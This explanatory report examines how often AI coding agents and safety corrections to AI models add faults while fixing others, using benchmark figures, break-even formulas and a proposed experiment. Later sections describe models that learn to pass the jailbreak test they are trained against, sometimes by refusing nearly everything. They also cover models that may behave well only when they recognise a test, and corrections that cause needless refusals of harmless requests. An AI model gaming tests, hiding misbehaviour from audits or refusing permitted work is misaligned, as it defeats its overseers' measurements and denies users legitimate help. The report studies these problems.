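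The experiments used two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two editing methods. In one, the model rewrote the whole program. In the other, it named the single most important bug and supplied one passage to find and another to replace it. The two measures were a repair rate, r, the chance that an incorrect program is correct after the next round, and a damage rate, d, the chance that a correct program is incorrect after the next round. The paper calls these α and β, but its β is a probability for a whole program, not the number of faults added per repair. The table gives the rates when the model always chose its most probable output.

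| Model and way of editing | Programs at the start | Repair rate, r | Damage rate, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one edit at a time | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini, one edit at a time | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini, whole file | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, one edit at a time | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, one edit at a time | Incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% |
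| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, whole file | Incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% |

The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in seven of the eight rows. Single edits did much more damage than whole-file rewrites, and the gap was wider when the models chose their output partly at random. In that setting, single edits damaged 19 to 39 per cent of correct programs per round, and rewrites damaged less than 2 per cent. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a single edit may need a second edit to compensate for it, but they didn't test this directly.

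Many runs ended in a cycle, with the model repeatedly making and undoing the same changes. In one, Gemini changed a length calculation from l − k + 1 to l − k and then changed it back in the next round. Its explanation for the first edit supported the version it was removing. Cycles were longer and more common with single edits. Some cycles included both correct and incorrect versions, so whether the final program worked depended on when the loop stopped. Other runs stopped, possibly with bugs remaining, because the model tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file or replaced a passage with an identical one.

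These results are weak evidence about the damage rates of larger models. Both models are small and were already old in 2026, and the programs were single files with a median length of about 40 lines. The missing problem description may matter even more, because a good programmer couldn't tell whether l − k + 1 is right without knowing what the program is for. The paper leaves larger models, explicit goals and projects with several files to future work.

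### The long-run share of correct programs

The two rates imply a long-run result. Let c be the share of programs that are correct before a round. Of these, a share 1 − d stay correct, and a share r of the incorrect ones become correct, so the share after the round is

c(1 − d) + (1 − c)r = r + (1 − r − d)c.

This equals c, and the share stops changing, when

c = r/(r + d).

Each round closes a fraction r + d of the gap between the current share of correct programs and the long-run share. In the first row of the table, r = 0.062 and d = 0.293, so the long-run share is 0.062/0.355, or 17.5 per cent. If every program is correct at the start, about 71 per cent are correct after one round, 27 per cent after five, and under 19 per cent after ten.

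The same value, 17.5 per cent, is the break-even point. Another round helps on average if fewer of the programs than this are correct, and does harm if more are. Most of the code in a product that people use works, so the damage rate matters far more there than the repair rate. Where 90 per cent of programs are correct, one round at these rates repairs 0.6 per cent of all programs and breaks 26 per cent.

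The formula assumes that every program has the same r and d in every round, so the long-run share doesn't depend on whether the programs started out correct. The rates in the table don't fit this assumption. For Gemini with whole-file rewrites, the formula gives a long-run share of 20 per cent from the rates for initially correct programs and 58 per cent from the rates for initially incorrect ones. This is because r and d vary between programs.

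The real loop can also stop changing a program. If the model always chooses its most probable output and returns a program unchanged, it will do the same in every later round, so that program's damage rate is zero from then on. If half of the correct programs reach this state at once, at least half stay correct, whatever the average rates suggest. The averages probably also give too much weight to programs that the model keeps changing, because a run of 40 rounds contributes many more observations than a run that settles in the first round. A program in a mixed cycle never settles as correct or faulty. The formula is therefore useful for predicting the direction of change, but it predicts the final share poorly.

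### Agents that work from failing tests

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a loop closer to the repair-driven case. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the agents try to bring it up to a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements in plain language, and a second agent implements them. Most of the failures come from features that don't exist yet, so the work mixes repair with development.

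The benchmark counts a regression whenever a change makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, finished more than half without one. Newer models scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, and models released in 2026 gained the most.

Regressions became more frequent over the rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence of a trend, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, the share of tests affected by each regression shrank. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the models finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which would cause more frequent but smaller regressions.

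Suppose each round carries the same independent chance q of a regression. The chance of 20 clean rounds is (1 − q)^20, so a clean-task share of 0.25 gives

q = 1 − 0.25^(1/20) = 6.7 per cent,

and a share of 0.5 gives 3.4 per cent. A model that needed only ten rounds per task would have a q of 12.9 per cent for the same 0.25.

None of these figures is β. A round can contain five changes, most of which aren't repairs, and q counts a round once however many faults it adds. The number of broken tests also differs from the number of faults, because one fault can break many tests and some faults aren't covered by any test. The independence assumption is doubtful too, because some projects are surely easier to damage than others. If a few fragile projects account for most of the regressions, q is too high for the rest. The figures are still useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, or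 one model before and after a team changes how it uses the model.

### Models of mid and late 2026

Newer models cause fewer regressions, but they still cause some. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent isn't told the results. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. The last column of the table uses the same formula as before to convert the share of attempts with a regression into the chance of a regression per request.

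| Model | Attempts in which a passing test broke | Chance per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 42.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 22.9% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.8% | 2.8% |

The rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell by about half within four months. Results are less regular on *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing. There, 27.1 per cent of Claude 4.6's patches broke at least one existing test, against 16.1 per cent for Claude 4.7. Among OpenAI's Codex models, the share rose from 28.1 per cent to 36.7 and then fell to 23.6 over three versions, although each version solved more tasks than the last.

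One patch by Claude 4.7 in that framework was therefore about six times as likely to break a test as one request to Claude Opus 4.8 in Cuadron and Gupta's chains. The models are too similar in age to explain most of that gap. Differences in the project, the size of the change and test coverage must account for most of it, so no single β describes all AI agents, just as none describes all human programmers.

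The chains also provide evidence on Shooman and Natarajan's untested assumption that a program's existing faults make new ones more likely. When no earlier request had failed, GPT-6 Astra completed the next one 93.9 per cent of the time. With one earlier failure still in the code it completed 89.4 per cent, with two 78.3 per cent, and with three or more 69.1 per cent. Part of this decline could be because hard requests come in clusters. Cuadron and Gupta checked by running the same requests from the human developers' own code, where agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code containing an undetected mistake. On code that had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well with their own work as with the developers'.

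*EvoCode-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of successive requests, reports a similar result. Of 21,234 rounds that agents failed, 57 per cent were solvable from a clean reference version of the code. Some of these would have succeeded on a second try from any starting point, so the 57 per cent overstates the share of failures caused by earlier mistakes.

Agents in an unattended chain repair very little. Only 14 to 33 per cent of failed tests ever passed again, because no failure report reached the agent. In the models' terms, the detection rate is close to zero.

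Cuadron and Gupta sent an agent a bare message that verification had failed and gave it one round to repair the mistake. Among the ten models, this raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 points and the share of chains with a broken test by 3 to 9 points. These figures allow a rough estimate of R, the number of new faults per repaired mistake, for current models. The models' first attempts contained 4,787 failed requests in 2,800 chains, or about 1.7 per chain. If each one set off a repair round, the extra breakages come to 0.02 to 0.05 per round. The paper puts the share of mistakes repaired in one round at a tenth to a third in one place and a third to a half in another. Dividing the breakages per round by this share gives an R between 0.04 and 0.5. The true value could be higher, because a chain that had already broken a test isn't counted again if it breaks another, and the hidden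 tests miss some faults.

In the same experiments, which used GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Cuadron and Gupta sometimes rejected correct work. About 98 per cent of these needless repair rounds left the work passing, so the damage rate d was about 2 per cent, against 29 per cent for Gemini's single edits. With GPT-5.6's repair rate r of 31 per cent, r/(r + d) is 94 per cent. The two settings differ in much more than the model, since the GPT agents had a written specification and could run code.

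The assumption of a constant repair rate fails here too. If each round repaired about 30 per cent of the remaining mistakes, eight rounds would repair 94 per cent. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired 54 to 59 per cent in eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Some mistakes are easy to repair, while others are ones the agent that made them can hardly detect. Telling the agent once which tests failed worked as well as about three rounds of rejecting its code without details.

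*SWE-Chain* (2026) asks agents to carry out a series of package upgrades, and it also gave them an extra round for fixing. Average precision, which falls when an upgrade breaks things, rose from 54.0 to 65.4 per cent, while the share of required behaviour that the agents delivered rose only from 39.7 to 44.8 per cent. The extra round mostly removed regressions and fragile code that the first round had added, which is an example of R below 1.

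### AI-written changes in real projects

Benchmarks can't show how often users or maintainers later find a fault. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes) that popular open-source projects had merged, or accepted, between December 2024 and July 2025. They searched for later fixes to the same files within 30 days, and used human annotators and a language model to confirm that these repaired the earlier change. Of the 4,505 changes with a full 30-day record, 4.5 per cent had a confirmed fix.

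In a comparison of human and AI-written changes from the same period, 3.68 per cent of the AI-written changes and 2.34 per cent of the human ones had confirmed fixes. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Part of the gap could arise because people give agents different kinds of tasks.

The merged changes included new features, so this isn't a bad-fix rate. If bug fixes by AI agents went wrong 1.6 times as often as human fixes, and the field studies' R of 0.05 to 0.3 rose in proportion, R would be 0.08 to 0.5. That is below 1 and in the same range as the estimate from the benchmark chains, but neither estimate is precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

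The 30-day window misses faults that surface slowly. Half of the fixes arrived in the first week. If every fault had the same detection rate, that rate would be about 0.63 per week, and the window would include 93 per cent of the faults. But a fault that takes a year to surface, such as the library's February line, would rarely appear in a 30-day record. Of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes, 69.6 per cent were written by the agent that made the change and 27.4 per cent by humans. If agents' fixes go wrong as often as their other changes, they add a second round of faults, but at these rates the total hardly changes.

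A repair also has to remove the fault it targets, and AI does this less often than the people in the field studies. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to repair 832 real bugs in Java projects. Between 21.0 and 55.9 per cent of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the form of the question. They also examined 812 repairs by hand and judged 72.7 per cent to be flawed, including some that passed every test. A team that merged every patch without checking it would have a p of at most 0.21 to 0.56, and the break-even β would fall with it. At p = 0.21, about one new fault in every five repairs would stop the program from improving. Teams that discard patches that fail tests have a much higher p for the patches they merge.

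### Claims that AI can find every vulnerability

In 2026 some developers began to claim that AI search could find every security flaw in a product. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been working with Anthropic since February. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model led to fixes for 22 security-related bugs in Firefox 148, and an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150 that April. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that the defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further in an interview with Wired. Jacobs quotes him in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* as saying that, as far as Mozilla can tell, the tools cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs".

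A program has finitely many defects at any given moment because its length is finite. Whether search can exhaust them depends on three quantities from the models: the detection rate, the number of faults that new code adds, and the number that fixes add.

The jump from 22 bugs to 271 is a reason for caution. It happened because Mozilla had a better model and a better system for running it, not because the program had acquired hundreds of new flaws in two releases. Two of the bugs Mozilla has described were 15 and 20 years old and had survived years of automated testing. So when one tool stops finding bugs, a later tool may still find more. A direct test is to run two searches independently and compare them. If one finds 271 flaws, another finds 200, and 150 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 271 × 200/150, or about 361, of which 40 remain unfound. Two AI models probably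 share some blind spots, which would make that estimate too low.

Later counts neither support nor disprove exhaustion. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reported 76 Firefox vulnerabilities at the end of September, nearly half of them critical. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) gives 77 for the release it covered in mid-October.

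These counts are well below April's and well above an ordinary month in 2025. If a single sweep had removed all the existing flaws, then five months later people should be finding only flaws from new code, perhaps at the old rate or lower. But outside researchers have the same tools and newer models find rarer bugs, and either could keep the count up. The figures also may not count the same thing, since one entry in a security advisory can cover several bugs. The counts alone don't show which flaws are old, so somebody would have to trace each flaw to the commit that introduced it and see how many date from after April.

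The fixes themselves must have added some bugs. Su and colleagues found that 12.2 per cent of Firefox changes of all kinds introduced a bug. At that rate, about 50 of April's 423 fixes did so, though most of those bugs would not be security flaws. Mozilla published its claim in the week of the release, too early to count these new bugs. Ordinary development is a larger source of bugs. Developers merged about 1,400 changes a month during the period of that study, and at the same rate about 170 of them would introduce a bug.

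Under the linear growth law, a higher detection rate leaves fewer faults but never none. Mozilla's experience is good evidence of a large rise in the detection rate, but not evidence about the rate at which new faults arrive. Mozilla notes in a footnote that more AI in development could make code outgrow human understanding. That would raise the rate of new faults.

Mozilla's engineers also describe a way to remove flaws without repairing them one by one. Outside researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates each website, by altering shared objects called prototypes. The engineers changed the design to freeze these objects by default. In the logs of the AI search, they later saw many failed attempts to escape this way. Replacing 50 separate repairs with one design change would cut the opportunities for a bad fix from 50 to one.

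### What each safeguard changes

**Regression tests** lower β. An agent that must pass every existing test before its change is merged can't add the faults those tests detect. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect for 100 real security flaws in Python projects. AI tools produced 119 patches that stopped the attack, but 15 of these failed the projects' other tests because they broke something else. A manual check confirmed that 98 of the remaining 104 were equivalent to the developers' own fixes. The tests therefore reduced the share of doubtful patches from 18 per cent (21 of 119) to 6 per cent (6 of 104).

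Security tests and functional tests catch different mistakes. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, 72.3 per cent of the patches in their failure analysis passed only one of the two kinds. Tests also need to come from somewhere other than the agent. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Agents most often failed by breaking behaviour outside the request, which their tests for new code are unlikely to cover.

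Independent review also lowers β, but it rejects some good repairs. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of their ten models to judge finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53 per cent of the time. Lenient models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations, and strict models rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose a strict reviewer rejects 65 per cent of the wrong changes and 50 per cent of the correct ones, about the best separation any model achieved. If the wrong changes carry all the new faults, R falls by 30 per cent, but the team loses half of its correct changes. A human reviewer may do much better, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4 per cent of AI-written pull requests had no recorded human review.

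Reverting a bad fix removes the faults it added but restores any fault it repaired, so it lowers both β and p. In the library team's log of 1,000 fixes, 70 fixes added 110 faults, and 60 of those 70 had also removed the fault they targeted. If the team reverted all 70, β would fall from 0.11 to zero and p from 0.94 to 0.88. The net number of faults removed per fix would rise from 0.83 to 0.88, and R would drop to zero. The gain is larger when bad fixes add several faults each, and smaller when later changes depend on the fix. An agent also needs a record of what the team reverted and why, or it may propose the same edit again, as Gemini did with its length calculation.

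A stopping rule limits the edits an agent makes to code that is already correct, which the sweep model represents by δ and the two-state model by its damage rate. It doesn't change p or β for a genuine repair. "Stop when you find no more bugs" is a weak rule, because an agent can keep raising false alarms indefinitely. A better rule is to edit only after a test has reproduced the failure. Mozilla credits such tests for the change in its results. Its earlier AI searches produced too many false reports to be practical, and the later system wrote and ran test cases that showed which bugs were real. With this rule, the search is failure-driven again, and the threshold at β = p applies.

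Making a model more reluctant to edit is not enough. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that corresponds to "this code has a bug". When they suppressed it, the model immediately stopped editing, so it damaged no correct programs but also repaired none of the incorrect ones.

If an agent cannot reproduce failures, the number of sweeps can be set in advance. With s = 0.3, δ = 1 and 100 faults at the start, a fifth sweep would begin with about 26 faults, remove eight and add one. But if new faults cause failures ten times as often as old ones, as they might after a search that has already removed the frequent ones, the added fault would cause more failures than removing the eight would prevent, and sweeps of the library should stop after the fourth.

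## Applying the test to repeated correction of an AI model's behaviour

Corrections to an AI model's behaviour are harder to trace than a coding agent's bad edit, where the version history shows which lines changed. A trained model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and no single weight produces a given reply. After a bad reply, developers can train the model further on better examples (fine-tuning), add a standing instruction or put a filter in front of it. Each of these repairs follows an observed failure, as in Ohba and Chou's model, so it makes sense to ask whether such repairs add faults faster than they remove them.

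### What to count

Suppose the library puts an AI assistant on its website, and the assistant tells a reader how to peel the security tag off a book. The staff add an instruction never to discuss removing tags. Another reader then asks what to do about a tag that fell off at home, and the assistant refuses to answer.

The terms could carry over like this:

- A *fault* is a request that gets an unacceptable reply more often than an agreed limit, say one time in ten. The limit is necessary because a model can answer the same request differently each time.
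- A *repair* is one change to the weights, instructions or filters, made after a failure.
- An *added fault* is a request that the model handled acceptably before the change and doesn't afterwards.

Refusing a harmless request has to count as a fault, or a model that refused everything would have no faults. R is then the number of requests a correction breaks divided by the number it fixes. The library knows of one request that the correction broke and one that it fixed, but nobody has tried the hundreds of similar requests.

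### How far the analogy holds

A correction to a model can change its behaviour elsewhere, much as an edit to a shared routine can break every program that calls it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how this happens with refusals. A small training step on one prompt raises the chance of the same reply to another prompt, roughly in proportion to how similar the two are. They measure similarity by comparing the directions in which training on each prompt pushes the model's weights. Harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", stayed very similar to harmful ones throughout safety training, so teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts also taught it to refuse these harmless ones.

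Testing is also incomplete in both cases. *Hair-Trigger Alignment (2026)* argues that tests of a model's replies can't guarantee how it will behave after its next update, even if the update uses harmless data. If so, ordinary development can add behavioural faults independently of corrections, as in the time-driven models.

The main difficulty with the analogy is that behaviours aren't separate from one another. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal? (2026)*, a training method cut a model's learned sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 62.0 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but raised its refusal of harmful requests by only 2.1 per cent. A selected version of the method raised refusal under pressure from the user by 41.1 per cent. Nobody could have known beforehand whether to count these three behaviours as one fault or three.

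One correction can also remove a whole class of failures, so a repair can remove well over one fault. The break-even rule still holds, because R compares the total faults added with the total removed. If the library's instruction stops 40 harmful replies about tags and causes 10 needless refusals, R is 0.25. But R now depends on which requests are on the list. The starting number of faults, a, is also no longer meaningful, because there is no practical limit to the number of possible requests. The share of real requests that go wrong is a better quantity to track.

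Some added faults are old weaknesses that a repair exposes. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription (2026)* describes systems that chain several language-model steps together, in which later steps learn to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. Correcting an early step can make the whole system worse. This is an added fault by the definition above, even though the repair was correct.

### Corrections that make a model refuse too much

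Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, came closest to measuring R for corrections aimed at particular failures. They collected 400 harmful replies that eight open models had given. For each reply, they wrote 19 variants of the harmful prompt and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. They tested four methods of *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, on four of the models.

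Before steering, the models refused 18 to 40 per cent of the harmful prompts and answered 97 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones. The table gives R for each method, calculated here as the net drop in harmless prompts answered divided by the net rise in harmful prompts refused.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
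| AdaSteer | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| CAST | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| AST | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

AST, the least selective method, steers the model on every prompt, while the others are designed to adjust the steering to the prompt. Every value of R is below 1, but each set has 20 harmful prompts and only ten harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, AST on Gemma would have an R of 1.02. Even AlphaSteer on Gemma would reach 1 if users sent 12 harmless lookalikes for every harmful prompt, and real users probably send more than that. A harmful reply can do far more damage than a needless refusal, so developers also need to weight the two by severity, as a maintenance team does with failures.

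General tests can miss this kind of damage. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours that Llama answered by 26.3 points. The damage from AST was easier to see because AST also lowered the four models' MMLU scores by 6 to 22 points.

Instructions can have a similar effect. In *PsychoSafe (2026)*, a standing instruction raised a model's refusal rate from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent on 200 unsafe prompts, and from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent on 250 safe prompts that looked unsafe. It fixed a net 39 prompts and broke a net 27, so R was about 0.7. A fine-tuned version refused only 3.6 to 9.2 per cent of the safe prompts.

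Published figures on safety training usually omit the model's results before training. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 95 per cent of harmful prompts, but answered only 34 to 87 per cent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, depending on the test set. Calculating R would require the same model's results on the same prompts before training. Lu and colleagues did track the smallest model through training, and its refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, but their curves show only the share of prompts refused, not which prompts changed.

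Their remedy shows that the number of added faults depends on the repair method. They added a training stage that taught the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart before it learned to refuse, which raised the worst of those figures from 34 to 71 per cent. Safe replies to harmful prompts fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. The wording of the training examples also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models that learned from explanations of why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models that learned from refusal statements, with training sets of both 256 and 2,048 examples.

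### Ten failures corrected by AI researchers

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reports that standard safety training often also lowers a model's general usefulness. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe an Anthropic project that tried to prevent this. They used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, each limited to about 30 minutes on one processor. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

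The project ran three general tests on every corrected model to catch damage elsewhere: 300 MMLU questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can check. It rejected a method only if the corrected model's 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's.

Anthropic's summary says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", but the appendix of the full report shows that scores for following instructions fell after all ten corrections, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 prompts, the check fails to flag most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If the corrections had no real effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The runs share five starting models, so they aren't fully independent, but the falls are still unlikely to be chance.

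R can't be calculated here because the report gives only scores for whole tests. The project ran the same 700 general prompts on every model, so a list of the prompts that changed from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, would provide part of the missing data. The project would also need to test the model after each correction for the nine failures that the correction didn't target.

Two larger runs scored ten kinds of failure together, using 548 adversarial conversations with each corrected model. Of 340 corrected versions of a 32-billion-weight model, 116 improved on all ten. The most common regression was giving more useful help with harmful projects, which happened in 135 versions. The checks rejected 73 versions, 69 of them for refusing too much. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a combined scale where 100 means no failures remain, while one that the refusal check rejected scored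 48.0. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from refusing more.

These runs measured refusals in the same adversarial conversations and included no separate set of ordinary requests, so a model that had become awkward with everyday questions could have passed. A version of R based only on the ten failures would also miss this damage.

### Corrections made one after another

Most of these studies make each correction to a fresh copy of the same model. *Mind the Gaps (2026)*, for example, repairs one coding problem at a time and measures how performance changes on a fixed set of problems, averaged over 132 repairs. With the paper's own repair method, a measure of textual overlap with reference answers fell by 0.14 and 2.03 per cent on two large models and 4.11 per cent on a small one. Real products accumulate corrections, and their combined damage may differ from the sum of the damage each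 repair does separately.

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on accumulation. Its system improves an agent's written instructions by proposing patches based on the agent's past attempts at tasks. In one experiment on spreadsheet tasks, the system added the best-looking patch at each step. When the patches came from failed attempts, scores rose for a few steps and then levelled off. Ni and colleagues say this happened because some patches fixed their target tasks but broke others that the agent had previously got right, and because many later patches largely repeated earlier ones. Where breakages cancel out the fixes, R is about 1, but calculating it for each step would take separate counts of the tasks fixed and broken.

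Merging all the patches at once did better than editing the instructions after each attempt, with 65.8 per cent of held-out tasks passed against 61.8 per cent. There was little difference with a smaller model. These corrections were to instructions for getting tasks right, so the results may not predict what happens when developers correct a model's conduct.

Results for repeated safety corrections depend on the method. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace (2025)*, testers alternated between searching for harmful replies and training the model to avoid them. Storing each round's correction in a small set of add-on weights steadily improved safety with little loss elsewhere, whereas retraining all the weights of a Llama model severely reduced its MMLU score. These results are averages over whole tests, so calculating R would again require a record of individual prompts.

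Corrections could also interfere with one another. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) corrected toxic language, gender bias and harmful replies with short learned prefixes that developers add to a model's input. They describe the patches as composable, but in their main experiments they train and test a separate patch for each problem. An R measured that way would not include any damage that appears only when several patches are used together.

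### The missing experiment

Canesse and colleagues name the build-up of damage across many repairs as a subject for future work. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Write 2,000 prompts covering many behaviours, both harmful requests and ordinary ones, with a written standard for an acceptable reply. Keep them away from the people and programs making the corrections.
2. Ask the original model each prompt 20 times and record which prompts exceed the agreed failure limit.
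3. Let users or testers find a failure outside this set, and make one correction.
4. Run all 2,000 prompts again and count those fixed and those broken.
5. Write 200 fresh prompts, and run them on the new model and on every earlier version.
6. Repeat from step 3 for 30 rounds.

The main set needs to be large. If 1,900 prompts pass and a correction breaks one in a hundred of them, the second run should show about 19 new failures, with a standard deviation of about four. A set of 200 would show about two, which is too few to tell a harmful correction from a harmless one. The 31 runs of the main set require 1.24 million replies.

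Some prompts will switch between pass and fail by chance, so the experiment needs a control that runs an unchanged model twice. Suppose that in the control 15 prompts go from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. If a correction appears to fix 45 prompts and break 25, the raw R is 25/45, or 0.56, but subtracting the chance changes gives 10/30, or 0.33. Chance changes are equal in both directions on average, so they pull the measured R towards 1.

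If the model does better on the fixed set than on fresh prompts from the same source, the corrections have probably begun to fit that set. Running fresh prompts on old versions also shows when a fault appeared. A prompt that passes on every version up to the seventh and fails from the eighth onwards points to the correction that produced the eighth. SZZ, the method that traces a software fault back through the version history, is a less reliable way to find the change responsible.

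The experimenters should report R for each round, separately for harmful and ordinary requests. A steady value below 1 would fit the repair-driven models. A rising value could mean that corrections interfere with one another, or only that fewer failures remain to fix, so the experimenters should also report the number broken per correction. As a comparison, they could train a copy of the original model once on all 30 failures. If that copy had fewer faults than the model corrected 30 times in succession, that would be a reason to retrain from the original, much as a software team might rewrite a program.

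### What a falling count of failures shows

If testers keep working the same way and reports of a failure become rarer, users will probably meet that kind of failure less often. The drop in reports is much weaker evidence about the faults nobody is finding, because a correction can make faults harder to detect as well as reduce their number.

Suppose a model has 100 faults and an audit finds 90 of them. Each correction then raises the number of faults by 5 per cent and lowers the chance that the audit finds any given fault by 10 per cent. After ten corrections the model has 163 faults but the audit finds only 51, so the developers would see a 43 per cent improvement even though the model had got worse.

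A model can learn to pass the test it is trained against. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, three teams of agents each worked against a single test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. The typical agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on its own test. On tests the agents hadn't worked against, the average change was close to zero. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse nearly everything, and in the worst case it answered only 6 per cent of harmless prompts.

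The model may also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. In their larger runs, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on another AI model to spot that awareness in a conversation, and a model could notice a test without showing it.

Anthropic's review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models shows why a falling measure of misbehaviour should be interpreted with caution. Anthropic found that a problem it calls biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, and thought that updated training was responsible. But the audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the incidents revealed. Anthropic has since added tests for those behaviours, and a later fall in scores on them would need the same caution.

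Fault seeding can help show whether a drop in reported failures comes from fewer faults or poorer detection. Before each round, developers could train copies of the current model to misbehave in known ways and give them to the auditors without saying which copies they are. For example, the auditors might catch 18 of 20 such copies at the start but only 6 of 20 after ten corrections, while reported failures fall from 90 to 51. Dividing each count of reported failures by the share of copies caught gives an estimated rise from about 100 faults to 170. Planted faults are usually easier to find than real ones, as van Pul warned about software, so even these estimates are probably too low.
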